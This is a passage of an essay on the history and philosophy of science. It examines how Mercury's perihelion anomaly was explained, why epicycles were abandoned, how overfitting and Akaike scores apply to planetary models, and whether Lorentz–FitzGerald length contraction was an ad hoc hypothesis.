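Albert Einstein's colleague Erwin Freundlich examined Seeliger's proposal in June 1915, as Norton (2016) describes in *Inference to the Best Explanation*. Matter inside Mercury's orbit would advance the perihelion and matter outside would hold it back, so knowing the total mass was not enough to settle the question. Freundlich compared the densities Seeliger needed with other properties of the zodiacal light, including how much such matter would slow the planets moving through it. He concluded that the real density had to be much too low to explain the perihelion's advance.

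Norton argues that general relativity depended on Seeliger's failure, and that its elegance could not have saved it if Seeliger had been right. In his example, if astronomers had found Vulcan where Le Verrier expected it, Newton's theory would have accounted for Mercury's whole advance. General relativity would have added another 43 arcseconds, contradicting the observations. Enough dust in the right places would have had the same result. Seeliger came very close, because his proposal was sound in principle and failed only because there happened to be too little dust.

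The physicist Wolfgang Pauli was still comparing the two explanations in 1921, after Freundlich's paper, and credited Einstein's with "at least the advantage that no arbitrary parameters are needed".

Norton is right that elegance would not have helped, but he goes too far when he says that the support for general relativity came almost entirely from the failure of its competitors. The earlier version of the theory that Einstein was working on in 1913 gave an advance of only 18 arcseconds, so Mercury would have remained unexplained even if every rival had failed.

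### Einstein's calculation

Einstein announced the result in November 1915. For a single planet and the Sun, the orbit in general relativity obeys, to a very good approximation,

d²u/dφ² + u = μ/h² + 3μu²/c²

Here u is 1 divided by the planet's distance from the Sun, φ is the angle it has travelled, μ is the gravitational constant times the combined mass of the two bodies, h measures the planet's angular momentum, and c is the speed of light. Without the last term, this is Newton's equation and the solution is an ellipse that stays still. With it, the ellipse turns on each orbit by an angle (in radians) of

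6πμ / (c²a(1 − e²))

where a is the orbit's mean distance and e its eccentricity. For Mercury that comes to just over a tenth of an arcsecond, or 43 arcseconds a century. Every quantity in the formula was known in advance, so there was nothing to adjust.

Einstein's theory, like Hall's exponent, had consequences for the other planets. The table gives the advance in arcseconds per century, using figures that Smith collected.

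| | Unexplained in 1895 | Hall's law | Einstein's theory | Unexplained by Newton, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.4 ± 2.1 | 43.4 | 43.0 | 43.1 ± 0.5 |
| Venus | 10.6 ± 36.5 | 17.0 | 8.6 | 8.4 ± 4.8 |
| Earth | 6.9 ± 7.8 | 10.5 | 3.8 | 5.0 ± 1.2 |
| Mars | 9.0 ± 3.8 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Hall's law fit the planetary figures available in 1915 slightly better than Einstein's theory did, because its value for Mars fell within the stated error and Einstein's did not. Einstein suggested that the perihelion advance was established only for Mercury and left the decision to the astronomers. Later observations of the other three planets matched his values rather than Hall's.

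The Moon's motion had ruled out Hall's law but not Einstein's, because Einstein's correction depends on the strength of gravity and comes to only 0.06 arcseconds a century for the Moon's orbit around the Earth.

Einstein was trying to extend special relativity to accelerated motion, not to explain Mercury's orbit, and that work led him to gravity. Still, Mercury's orbit was the only observational support for the new theory until the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers tested its prediction that the Sun's gravity bends starlight.

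### Residuals as evidence for the theory that produced them

It may look dogmatic that astronomers went on assuming Newton's law while they searched for things to blame. Smith argues that this was how they tested it. In his account, their research went round a loop:

1. Calculate the orbits as if the theory were exact and the known forces were the only ones.
2. Compare the result with observations and look for a residual with a definite pattern.
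3. Find a physical source for the residual, and confirm it through other effects that the source must have.
4. Put the source and all its effects into the calculation, and start again.

The procedure assumes the theory at every step, but it is not viciously circular, because it can fail at the third step. If the theory is false, a residual should eventually appear for which nobody can find a source that the theory permits. Each success also limits how the next residual can be explained. For example, astronomers could not explain Mercury's advance simply by assuming that Venus was heavier, because Venus also pulls on the Earth and Mars, and the calculation already included those effects.

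Scientists can see a small residual only after they have correctly subtracted the larger effects. Jupiter and Saturn disturb Uranus by more than the two-arcminute discrepancy that led to Neptune, so astronomers would have missed the pattern if they had left these disturbances out. Finding it was evidence that they had the pull of Jupiter and Saturn about right.

Smith's best example concerns the Moon. Astronomers already knew that tidal friction slows the Earth's rotation, which makes the Earth an imperfect clock. In the early 1870s Newcomb noticed that the Moon was also departing from the best available tables in some other way, but he died in 1909 still unable to describe the deviation properly. In 1919 Brown published his finished theory of the Moon, which built on George William Hill's work and contained more than 1,400 terms derived from the law of gravity. To match the observations,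 Brown had to add one more term that he could not derive, which he called the "Great Empirical Term". Without it, the Moon's calculated position was off by up to 15 arcseconds, and the error followed a wave lasting about 225 years.

Either an unknown force was acting on the Moon or the Earth's rotation was speeding up and slowing down. Uneven rotation would be an error in the clock, making everything in the sky appear ahead of or behind its calculated place by an amount proportional to how fast it moves. The Moon moves through about three times as large an angle per day as Mercury, so Mercury would show the same wave at a third of the size, and Venus and the Sun would show it at a smaller size still. A force on the Moon would not produce matching waves in all of them.

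In 1939 the British astronomer Harold Spencer Jones scaled up the residuals of Mercury and the Sun by the ratio of the Moon's speed to theirs and found that they followed the curve of the Moon's residuals. Venus gave a similar result. The residuals matched because the Earth's rotation was irregular, and in 1950 astronomers replaced it as their standard of time. Atomic clocks later confirmed the irregularity and revealed smaller, faster variations.

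The matching waves in the motions of the Moon and Mercury appeared only after Brown and Newcomb had subtracted hundreds of Newtonian effects from both. If many of these effects had been wrong, the waves would not have lined up. This match was stronger evidence than a perfect fit between Brown's theory and the observations would have been, because astronomers adjust masses and orbits to fit their data, and some of that fit could have come from the adjusting.

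### Was the difference visible before 1915?

In 1859, nothing about Mercury's residual showed that it threatened Newtonian theory more than Uranus's had, and the recent success with Neptune was a good reason to try another planet. Smith quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that no single disagreement between theory and experiment "stands up and waves a flag and says, 'I am an important anomaly.'" The situation was hardly clearer fifty years later. Newcomb had worked for much of his life on small discrepancies in the motions of Mercury and the Moon, and he left both unsolved. The Moon's came from using the Earth's uneven rotation as a clock, and Mercury's came from the curvature of space and time. Astronomers also had unexplained motions in two comets, Encke's and Halley's.

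The time a residual had gone unexplained was also a poor guide to whether Newton's theory was wrong. Mercury's advance went unexplained for 56 years. Physicists took much longer to fully explain the Moon's long-term acceleration, which Edmond Halley noticed in the 1690s, but Newton's theory survived until they did so in about 1920.

The record of failed repairs is better evidence. Smith holds that no workable way to reconcile Mercury with Newton remained after Brown's result in 1903. That date is too early, because Seeliger had not yet made his proposal, which was only ruled out by Freundlich's analysis. By June 1915, however, anyone who read Freundlich's survey could see that unknown planets, a flattened Sun, Hall's exponent and Seeliger's dust had each failed on evidence other than Mercury's advance, whereas Neptune had passed the same kind of test within a day.

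An astronomer could therefore have known, a few months before Einstein's announcement, that none of the proposed sources explained Mercury's anomaly as Neptune had explained Uranus's. This was a good reason to take new theories of gravity seriously, but it did not show that Newton's theory was false, because there might have been a fifth source that nobody had thought of. Freundlich concluded only that the question still had no satisfactory answer. Smith likewise says that the anomaly's persistence was not enough to expose the limits of Newton's theory. Exposing them required a second theory that accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds and agreed with Newton's about the rest.

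### What survived the change

Einstein's success depended on Newton's theory. The advance of 43 arcseconds is what remains after astronomers subtract the 532 arcseconds that Newton's law attributes to the other planets. If general relativity had changed those 532 appreciably, the comparison would have been meaningless. Einstein had required his theory to agree with Newton's wherever gravity is weak and steady, so astronomers could still use the Newtonian figure. The residual thus showed that Newton's law is not exact, but it also strengthened the case for the Newtonian calculation of everything else in Mercury's motion.

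The sources of error that astronomers had found with Newton's theory also all remained valid. Neptune still explains the old errors in Uranus's predicted motion, and the tides still slow the Earth. Astronomers also continued the loop after general relativity replaced Newton's theory. Spencer Jones corrected Mercury's motion for general relativity before he compared it with the Moon's in 1939. Researchers still use Newton's law wherever its error is too small to matter, including in much of the work on unseen matter in galaxies.

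Physicists gave up the claim that Newton's law of gravitation holds exactly and everywhere, along with some of the assumptions beneath it. Newton's physics assumes that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't, regardless of who observes them, and that falling freely is different from moving with no force at all. Both assumptions are false in general relativity.

Smith points out that the new theory could have forced astronomers to withdraw some of the sources they had already identified. It did not, partly because their observations were too coarse to detect the differences between the two theories in those earlier cases, and partly because gravity in the solar system is unusually weak and steady. Astronomers had no way of knowing that two centuries of evidence for Newton's law had come from an unrepresentative sample.

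## Were epicycles abandoned because they could fit anything?

Le Verrier could not make Newton's law fit Mercury by adding matter wherever he liked, because the extra matter would also have disturbed Venus and the Earth. Medieval astronomers had more freedom in principle, since enough circles can reproduce almost any path. But they did not keep adding circles to their Earth-centred theory until it became too unwieldy to keep, as popular accounts say they did. Astronomers gave up the theory for other reasons.

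### What each device did

Seen from the Earth, a planet mostly drifts eastward against the stars, but sometimes it stops, moves backwards for a while and then resumes its course. In the 2nd century AD, Claudius Ptolemy of Alexandria reproduced this with two circles for each planet. The deferent is a large circle around the Earth. The planet moves around the epicycle, a smaller circle whose centre travels along the deferent. On the inner part of the epicycle, the planet moves in the opposite direction to the epicycle's centre, so it appears to go backwards.

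Planets also move unevenly in a way these circles alone do not reproduce. Ptolemy therefore shifted the centre of the deferent away from the Earth and added the equant, a point equally far from the centre on the other side. The epicycle's centre moves along the deferent at a varying speed, but an observer at the equant would see it move through equal angles in equal times.

Lyra (2020), in *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law*, calculated how much the shift and the equant improve predictions for Mars. He put the Sun in the middle, so that the Earth's motion replaces the epicycle, and compared the predicted and actual directions of Mars from the Earth. With uniform motion on a circle centred on the Sun, the errors reach 30 degrees. Moving the centre away from the Sun reduces the maximum error to 15 degrees, and adding the equant reduces it to half a degree, which is less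 than the roughly one-degree error in Ptolemy's observations.

The equant works because planets really move on ellipses. An ellipse has two foci, with the Sun at one and nothing at the other. Moore, Smith and Mertens (2026), in *Astronomia Ova*, show that the planet's angular speed around the empty focus is

√(1 − e²) / (r r′)

Here e is the eccentricity, r and r′ are the planet's distances from the two foci, and the units make the average speed and half the ellipse's length equal to 1. The two distances always add up to 2, so their product hardly changes if the orbit is nearly round. For Mars, whose eccentricity is 0.09, the speed varies by less than 1%. The empty focus is therefore almost an equant.

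### The circles nobody added

The 1969 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* stated that by the 13th century each planet had 40 to 60 epicycles. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, checked this by recomputing the Alfonsine Tables of about 1270. For each outer planet he found one epicycle, one off-centre deferent and one equant, with nearly all of Ptolemy's original numbers.

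Gingerich then used the tables to calculate daily positions for three centuries. The positions closely matched the almanacs of Johannes Stöffler, the most successful almanac-maker of the early 1500s, who would surely have used an improved system if one had existed. Astronomers also had little basis for improving the Ptolemaic system, since they recorded almost no observations before 1450. Gingerich could find no crisis in Ptolemaic astronomy before Copernicus, though the historian Thomas Kuhn had called its state a scandal.

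In *On the Revolutions* (1543), Copernicus placed the Sun near the centre and set the Earth moving around it. This did not reduce the number of circles. Copernicus objected to the equant because it broke the rule of uniform circular motion, and he needed extra circles to replace it. For the planets' motions in longitude, Gingerich counts 18 circles in Copernicus's system and 15 in Ptolemy's.

Copernicus's system did not predict better either. Errors for Mars reached about 5 degrees in both Ptolemaic and Copernican almanacs. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* describes how the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe compared an almanac of each kind with his own observations. The Ptolemaic almanac missed Saturn by 7 arcminutes and the Copernican one by 2 degrees 24 arcminutes. For Mars, the Ptolemaic almanac was off by 2 degrees 40 arcminutes and the Copernican one by 1 degree 8 arcminutes. Ptolemy's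 system also did better for Venus, and Copernicus's for Jupiter.

### Any path from enough circles

Astronomers could have added circles, and the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960), proved how much they could have achieved. Represent a point in the plane by the complex number z = x + iy. Steady motion around a circle is then c·exp(ikt), where the size of c is the radius, its angle is the starting position, and k is the speed, negative for a planet going the other way. Each epicycle adds another such term:

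z(t) = c₁·exp(ik₁t) + c₂·exp(ik₂t) + … + cₙ·exp(ikₙt)

Now take any closed path f(t) that has a finite length and no jumps, with time measured so that one circuit takes 2π. The proof uses the Fourier series, a standard way of writing a repeating motion as a sum of simple ones:

1. For every whole number n, positive, negative or zero, calculate cₙ = (1/2π) ∫ f(t)·exp(−int) dt over one circuit.
2. Add the terms cₙ·exp(int) from n = −N to N, and call the sum S_N(t).
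3. For any tolerance ε, however small, there is an N large enough that S_N(t) stays within ε of f(t) at every moment.

Hanson used epicycles to construct square and triangular orbits. Combinations of circles whose periods have no common multiple can also approximate many paths that never exactly repeat.

Two circles of radius a and b, turning at the same speed in opposite directions, are enough for an ellipse:

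z(t) = a·exp(it) + b·exp(−it) = (a + b) cos t + i(a − b) sin t

The semi-axes are a + b and |a − b|. For an ellipse as round as the orbit of Mars, b is about 0.2% of a.

Differentiating z twice gives −z. A planet moving like this would accelerate towards the centre of the ellipse, and the acceleration would grow with its distance from the centre, as it does for a weight on a spring. Real planets trace ellipses because the Sun, at one focus, pulls them with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. So two quite different forces can produce the same shape.

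The timing does differ. The planet on the spring is slowest at both ends of the long axis, while a real planet is fastest at the end nearer the Sun and slowest at the other. But circles can reproduce the real timing too. For a nearly round orbit, a deferent and two epicycles give a good approximation, according to *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* (1999). The recipe for the coefficients uses only the path and its timing, so it works whatever force produced them, and its success is no evidence for any particular force.

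A good fit with few circles is more informative than a good fit with many. Ptolemy needed only one epicycle for each planet because the direction we see a planet in depends on two nearly circular motions, the planet's and the Earth's.

### Distances, phases and eight arcminutes

Ptolemy's predicted directions depend on the ratio of a planet's epicycle to its deferent. Doubling both circles leaves the planet's position in the sky unchanged, so Ptolemy could choose the scale separately for each planet. In Copernicus's system, each outer planet's epicycle is a reflection of the Earth's orbit, so these epicycles must all be the same size. The ratio of deferent to epicycle then gives each outer planet's distance from the Sun in astronomical units, about 1.5 for Mars, 5.2 for Jupiter and 9.5 for Saturn. The planets' periods increase with their distances, from 88 days for Mercury to 29 years for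 Saturn. Copernicus wrote in his preface that no part could be moved "without disrupting the remaining parts and the universe as a whole".

Gingerich regards this as an aesthetic advantage, and Smith (2014), in his lecture course *Philosophy 167*, holds that there were no empirical grounds for preferring Copernicus to Ptolemy. Forster (2006), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success*, disagrees. In a Sun-centred system, the motion of each planet provides a separate measurement of the Earth's motion relative to the Sun. These measurements could have conflicted, but they agree. Forster is right that this agreement is evidence for Copernicus over Ptolemy, but it does not show that the Earth moves, because Tycho's system gives the same agreement. In that system, the Sun circles a stationary Earth and the other planets circle the Sun.

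In 1610, Galileo's telescope provided a different kind of evidence. Ptolemy placed Venus's epicycle between the Earth and the Sun, where Venus could appear as a crescent but never as a nearly full disc. Galileo saw the full range of phases, so Venus had to pass behind the Sun. Astronomers could not have learned this from Venus's positions in the sky, however accurately they fitted them. But Venus also circles the Sun in Tycho's system, so astronomers could not use its phases to choose between Tycho and Copernicus.

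Andreas Osiander's foreword to Copernicus's book used Venus to argue that astronomical hypotheses need not be true. Venus's epicycle implied that the planet should appear more than four times as wide at its nearest as at its farthest, which Osiander thought experience had refuted. Seen through a telescope, its diameter varies by even more.

Johannes Kepler worked with Tycho's observations of Mars, which were accurate to 1 or 2 arcminutes. He began with a circle and an equant, but dropped Ptolemy's rule that the equant and the Sun must be equally far from the centre. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008), such a model can give the direction of Mars from the Sun to within about one arcminute. Its predictions of Mars's latitude, which depend on the planet's distance, were unsatisfactory. When Kepler adjusted the circle to get the distances right,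 the directions were wrong by up to 8 arcminutes. (Seen from the Earth, which sometimes passes close to Mars, an error of this size can grow to Lyra's half a degree.)

Ptolemy could not have detected an error of 8 arcminutes, but it was at least four times the error in Tycho's observations. Kepler gave up the circle and eventually arrived at the ellipse. He was fortunate to be working on Mars. Lyra finds that the equant errs by less than 2 arcminutes for Venus, Jupiter and Saturn, too little for Tycho's observations to expose, and Mercury is hard to observe because it is so close to the Sun.

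*Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* (2015) argues that Kepler could in principle have modified Ptolemy's model instead of replacing it, and that his choice was ultimately aesthetic. Hanson's theorem confirms that he could have modified it. But Kepler wanted a physical cause. He believed the Sun drove the planets, and an empty point like the equant cannot drive anything. Concern for accuracy alone would not have given him a reason to reject extra circles, but his account of the Sun's force did, even though it was wrong.

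### Seven methods, one level of accuracy

The elliptical shape of an orbit did not determine how a planet moves along it. Smith lists seven methods Isaac Newton knew in about 1680 for calculating orbits.

| Method | How it placed the planet at a given time | Where it got the average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler | equal areas in equal times | observation |
| Jeremiah Horrocks | equal areas in equal times | the planet's period |
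| Ismaël Boulliau | a geometric construction | observation |
| Thomas Streete | Boulliau's construction | the planet's period |
| Vincent Wing, at first | equal angles around a point that swings about the empty focus | observation |
| Vincent Wing, later | a construction of his own | observation |
| Nicholas Mercator | another construction | observation |

All seven methods were accurate to about 5 arcminutes. Streete's tables were the best overall, although he did not use Kepler's rule that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. None matched Tycho's observations everywhere, and none was good enough for the Moon.

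Kepler's area rule was also inconvenient. To find a planet at a given time, an astronomer has to solve

M = E − e sin E

for the angle E, where M increases steadily with time. No ordinary formula gives E, so astronomers had to approach the answer by repeated approximation. As Moore and colleagues recount, some of them found this ungeometric and assumed instead that the empty focus was an exact equant. Ptolemy's device thus outlived his circles by several decades.

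In the 1680s Newton gave astronomers a reason to prefer the area rule by proving that any body pulled towards a fixed centre obeys it, however the pull varies with distance. An exact equant at the empty focus does not follow from any such pull. Newton also concluded that none of the seven methods gave the true motions. Because the planets and the Sun all pull on one another, no planet follows an exact ellipse or repeats the same orbit.

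### Better fit, worse prediction

Statisticians call the modern form of the problem overfitting. A model with many adjustable numbers can fit the accidental errors in its data as well as the pattern, and then predict new data badly. Forster explains why fit alone cannot show that Kepler improved on Copernicus. Adding an epicycle to a model built from circles can never make its best fit worse, because the new model includes the old one as the special case in which the added circle has zero radius. (The same holds when researchers add entries to a feature dictionary.) Since planets depart slightly from Kepler's laws, some model with enough circles will fit their motions better than those laws do.

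In 1994 Forster and the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed that scientists should instead compare models by how well they can be expected to predict new data of the same kind. They used a theorem that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike had published in 1973. In one form, the Akaike score is

log L − k

L is the probability of the observations under the best-fitting version of the model, and k is the number of adjustable quantities. Subtracting k corrects for the part of the fit that comes merely from adjusting those quantities. An epicycle has three of them (a radius, a period and a starting position), so adding one improves the score only if it raises log L by more than 3, which makes the observations more than about 20 times as probable.

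Whether an extra epicycle is justified depends on how accurate the observations are. If chance errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, removing a discrepancy d from one observation raises log L by d²/(2σ²). For a discrepancy of 8 arcminutes and a typical error of 2 arcminutes, the gain is 8, so a single observation would justify the extra circle. With errors of one degree, like Ptolemy's, justifying it would take more than 300 such observations.

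Forster considers it plausible that Kepler's laws score better than any model made of circles, but he does not calculate the scores. Nobody had shown that the conditions of Akaike's theorem hold for such models. With enough accurate data, a model with many circles could score better than Kepler's.

Forster develops a deeper objection from work by Wayne Myrvold and William Harper, which is that the score leaves out Kepler's third law. Under this law, the cube of a planet's average distance from the Sun, divided by the square of its period, is the same for every planet. Astronomers can fit each planet's distance and period separately and then find that the ratios agree. That agreement was important evidence for Newton, but it does not improve the fit to any individual planet.

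A defender of the score could build the third law into the model, as Horrocks in effect did when he calculated distances from periods. For the six planets then known, this would remove five adjustable quantities and so save five points. But the saving would be the same whether astronomers had confirmed the law to one part in ten or one part in ten thousand, even though the second would be much stronger evidence. Forster therefore suggests a further test, leaving out a whole planet and predicting its ratio from the others. For Jupiter, with a period of 11.86 years, the other planets imply a distance of 5.20 astronomical units, which matches the measured distance.

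## Was length contraction a fair repair of the ether theory?

Between 1889 and 1892, two physicists patched the ether theory by proposing that every object shrinks slightly along the direction in which it moves. This proposal had a further consequence that could be tested, although philosophers later made it their standard example of an ad hoc repair, a change made only to remove an anomaly and with no further testable consequence. Its weakness was that nobody could explain why all matter should shrink by exactly the right amount.

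### What the ether explained

Nineteenth-century physicists knew that light behaves as a wave, and they assumed that a wave needs a medium to travel through. They called this medium the ether and supposed that it filled all of space. In the French physicist Augustin Fresnel's version, the ether stands still and the Earth moves through it.

Fresnel's theory explained aberration, a small yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars, which arises because a telescope moves while light travels down it. Light is slower in water, so one would expect a telescope filled with water to show an aberration a third larger, but the aberration stays the same. Fresnel's theory allowed for this, because he had assumed that a moving transparent body passes on part of its speed to the light inside it. The fraction is

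1 − 1/n²

where n is the body's refractive index, and for water it comes to 44%. This looks like an arbitrary patch, but Hippolyte Fizeau confirmed it in 1851 by sending light through running water, an independent check. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley repeated his experiment in 1886 and agreed.

James Clerk Maxwell's theory made the ether the medium for electricity and magnetism as well as for light, which it described as an electromagnetic wave. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz then derived Fresnel's fraction from a theory of charged particles in a stationary ether. With that fraction he could explain why no optical experiment had detected the Earth's motion to an accuracy of v/c, the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light. His theory still predicted effects that depend on v²/c². The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of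 light, so these effects would be about one part in a hundred million.

### Four-tenths of a fringe

Michelson had invented the interferometer, an instrument sensitive enough to look for them. A half-silvered mirror splits a beam of light in two and sends the halves along perpendicular arms. Mirrors at the ends of the arms reflect the halves back, and they recombine to form bright and dark bands called fringes. If one half is delayed relative to the other, the fringes move.

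Let each arm have length L, and let one of them point along the Earth's motion through the ether. On the way out the light chases a retreating mirror, and on the way back it meets an approaching one, so the round trip takes

T₁ = L/(c − v) + L/(c + v) = (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)

In the other arm the light has to travel slightly diagonally to keep up with the apparatus, which takes

T₂ = (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

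The first trip is longer by about Lv²/c³. Turning the instrument through 90° swaps the arms and reverses the difference, so the fringes should move by

2Lv² / (λc²)

where λ is the wavelength. Michelson first tried this in 1881, but he overlooked the diagonal path and so expected twice the correct shift. The true figure was only 0.04 of a fringe, too small for his apparatus to settle anything.

In the experiment described in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1887), Michelson and Morley used extra mirrors to lengthen the arms to 11 metres, or 20 million wavelengths. The expected shift was then 2 × (2 × 10⁷) × 10⁻⁸ = 0.4 of a fringe. They mounted the mirrors on a stone block floating on mercury, turned the block once every six minutes and read the fringes at 16 marks around the circle. The fringes drifted for reasons unrelated to the ether, on one day by about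 0.6 of a fringe per turn. But an ether effect would repeat every half turn, so they subtracted a steady drift and looked for that pattern in what was left.

Michelson and Morley concluded that any real shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected one and probably less than a fortieth. The shift depends on the square of the speed, so the Earth's speed through the ether had to be under a quarter of its orbital speed and was probably under a sixth. The Sun's motion might by chance have cancelled the Earth's during the July observations. To rule this out, they planned to repeat the experiment every three months, but they did not.

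A stationary ether explained aberration and Fizeau's result but not Michelson's. The obvious response was to adopt George Stokes's rival account of aberration, in which the Earth drags the nearby ether along, but Lorentz had already shown that the conditions Stokes needed contradicted each other. No consistent theory of a dragged ether explained all three results.

### The shrinking arm

In 1889 the Irish physicist George FitzGerald suggested in a letter to the journal Science that the lengths of objects change as they move through the ether. Few people noticed, and FitzGerald himself was unsure whether the letter had been printed. Lorentz hit on the same idea independently in 1892. In its usual form, an object of length L that moves lengthwise at speed v shrinks to

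L√(1 − v²/c²)

Putting this length into the formula for the first arm gives

T₁ = (2L/c) × √(1 − v²/c²) / (1 − v²/c²) = (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) = T₂

The two trips now take equally long, and turning the instrument changes nothing. A ruler laid along the arm would not reveal the contraction, because the ruler would shrink too. The effect is also tiny. At the Earth's orbital speed, it would shorten the planet's diameter by about 6 centimetres.

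Harvey Brown points out in *The origins of length contraction* (2001) that the experiment fixes only the ratio between an object's length along the motion and its width across it. Contraction along the motion alone was therefore one of several changes that would fit the result. Lorentz noted in 1895 that objects might instead widen across the motion, or shrink along it by half as much and widen across it by the same amount.

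Both men offered a physical reason. Physicists already knew that motion through the ether alters electric forces. FitzGerald thought it likely that the forces between molecules, which determine the size of a solid body, would change as well. Lorentz made the argument quantitative:

1. Take a set of charged particles at rest in the ether, with the electric forces on each in balance.
2. Set the whole system moving at speed v. By Maxwell's equations, the forces balance again if the arrangement shrinks along the motion by √(1 − v²/c²).
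3. Suppose that molecular forces respond to motion exactly as electric forces do.
4. Then every solid body shrinks by the same factor, which is the one Michelson's result requires.

The third step is the weak point, because nobody knew what molecular forces were. Lorentz acknowledged this in *The Relative Motion of the Earth and the Aether* (1892), writing that "we cannot ascribe great importance to this result". By 1899 he had also found that the argument allowed an unknown factor that would rescale the body in every direction, and he saw no way to determine it.

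Meanwhile, Lord Rayleigh and the American physicist DeWitt Brace found another anomaly. They reasoned that contraction should make a transparent body split light into two rays, but they saw no such splitting. Henri Poincaré complained that Lorentz might need a new hypothesis for every new fact. In 1904 Lorentz replied with a theory meant to cover all such experiments at any speed below that of light. He assumed that electrons contract too, and that all forces and masses, electrical or not, change with motion as the electrical ones do. He also tried to show that the unknown factor equals 1, but according to Brown the argument was convoluted and Lorentz later had doubts about it.

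### Which kind of ad hoc?

The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should expose their theories to refutation, cited the contraction as a typical ad hoc hypothesis. Adolf Grünbaum answered in 1959 that the hypothesis could be tested, and that an experiment by Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had refuted it.

Their test used an interferometer with unequal arms. If objects contract but clocks are unaffected by motion, light takes (2L/c)/√(1 − v²/c²) to go up and down an arm in any direction. With equal arms the two times always cancel. If one arm is longer by l, the difference between the two paths, counted in wavelengths, is

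(2l/λ) / √(1 − v²/c²)

This depends on v, the laboratory's speed through the ether, which the Earth's rotation increases at one time of day and decreases at another, so the fringes should shift back and forth daily. *An Experimental Test of Einstein's Time Transformation Equation* (Thorndike, 1930) describes an instrument whose arms differed in length by about 15 centimetres. If the Earth moved through the ether at 425 kilometres a second, the fringes would shift by a thousandth of their width, which Thorndike and Kennedy could detect in photographs taken every half hour. They found no such shift.

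Grünbaum was right that contraction alone has a consequence of its own, but "refuted" is a little strong. Thorndike stated that the result conflicts with contraction alone only if the Earth moves through the ether at more than about 100 kilometres a second. He thought this likely because the solar system moves at several hundred kilometres a second relative to distant nebulae. Ronald Laymon objected in *Independent Testability* (1980) that the experiment is too similar to Michelson's to count as an independent test. The calculation above counts against him on the main point, since contraction makes Michelson's result zero but not this one. A defender of the ether could restore agreement by adding that moving clocks run slow by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), an assumption already implicit in Lorentz's later equations.

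In 1973 Elie Zahar, using Imre Lakatos's theory of research programmes, distinguished three senses in which a hypothesis can be ad hoc. It may have no new consequences, it may have new consequences, none of them confirmed, or it may not fit the methods of the programme it is meant to save. Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, argues instead that a solution is ad hoc if it does not explain how the problem arose, or if nothing explains the solution itself, provided it is reasonable to ask for such an explanation.

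| Sense of "ad hoc" | Contraction alone | Lorentz's theory of 1904 |
|---|---|---|
| Devised to remove an anomaly | yes | yes |
| Has no further testable consequence | no | no |
| No further consequence confirmed | yes | no |
| Out of keeping with the programme | no | no |
| Lacks a good explanation | yes | partly |

The first sense is not a criticism, because it applies equally to Neptune. The 1904 theory also predicted how an electron's mass grows with its speed, and later experiments confirmed this, so the theory can't be faulted for having nothing confirmed.

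Zahar defended Lorentz by arguing that the contraction followed from the hypothesis about molecular forces, which suited a programme of explaining optics by the ether's action on matter. Critics replied that Lorentz had proposed the contraction to explain Michelson's result and found the supporting argument afterwards. Lorentz admitted in a 1915 letter to Albert Einstein, which Brown quotes, that the contraction came first, and he regretted not having stressed the molecular argument more from the start.

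The order of discovery matters less than either side supposed, since a good argument is no worse for arriving late. But this one needed unknown forces to imitate electric forces exactly, and the only evidence that they did was the failure to detect the ether. Jarrett Leplin located the trouble in the theory as a whole. In his account, as Smid reports it, an ad hoc hypothesis is a sign that a theory has several problems that can only be solved together. That describes Lorentz's position around 1900 well, when he had separate assumptions about lengths, forces and time. (It is also worth asking of repairs to sparse autoencoders, the small networks that learn feature dictionaries, whether each one removes only its own fault.)

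As a conjecture, length contraction was a fair repair because it kept a theory with real successes, had a physical motive, and experiments could have shown it to be wrong. Lorentz still had to explain why all matter contracted this way.

### Same equations, different theories

Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity starts from two principles: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and light in empty space has the same speed however its source moves. It is unclear whether he had Michelson's experiment in mind, but he did complain that the existing theory explained the current one way when a magnet moves past a wire and another way when the wire moves past the magnet, though the current is the same.

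Einstein derived the equations that Lorentz had used from the two principles, including the contraction formula and the slowing of clocks, but he removed the ether's state of rest. In Lorentz's theory, a rod really shrinks when it moves through the ether, and only clocks at rest in the ether show true time. Lorentz called the time in a moving system's equations "local time" and treated it as a mathematical aid. In Einstein's theory, two observers in relative motion each find the other's rods short because they disagree about which events happen at the same moment, and neither is more correct.

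No experiment could separate Einstein's theory from Lorentz's in its finished form, and Lorentz always maintained that the choice was a matter of taste. Most physicists disagreed, and the historian Michel Janssen's *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution* identifies the main reason. Lorentz had shown that Maxwell's equations keep their form for a moving system if one transforms lengths and times in a certain way. To explain why nobody could detect the ether, he then had to assume that the laws for all other matter share this property. His theory leaves this a coincidence, whereas Einstein's explains it by the structure of space and time, so any new law of matter must have the property too.

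*Lorentz Contraction vs. Einstein Contraction* (Giovanelli, 2017) recounts how the philosophers Moritz Schlick and Hans Reichenbach disagreed about this argument in 1925. Reichenbach argued that both theories include the same surprising fact, that rods of steel and wood agree with measurements made by light. He thought that explaining this fact would take a detailed theory of matter, and that until one existed, Einstein's explanation was as poor as Lorentz's. Schlick objected in a letter to Einstein that the contraction fitted naturally into Einstein's theory but was an addition to Lorentz's. Reichenbach is right that relativity does not explain what holds a steel rod together, but it does explain why steel and wood must agree, which Lorentz had to assume.

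Einstein also extended his approach to gravity and explained Mercury's anomalous precession of 43 arcseconds per century. The ether theory produced nothing comparable, but in 1905 nobody could have given that as a reason to prefer his approach.

### Dayton Miller's ether wind

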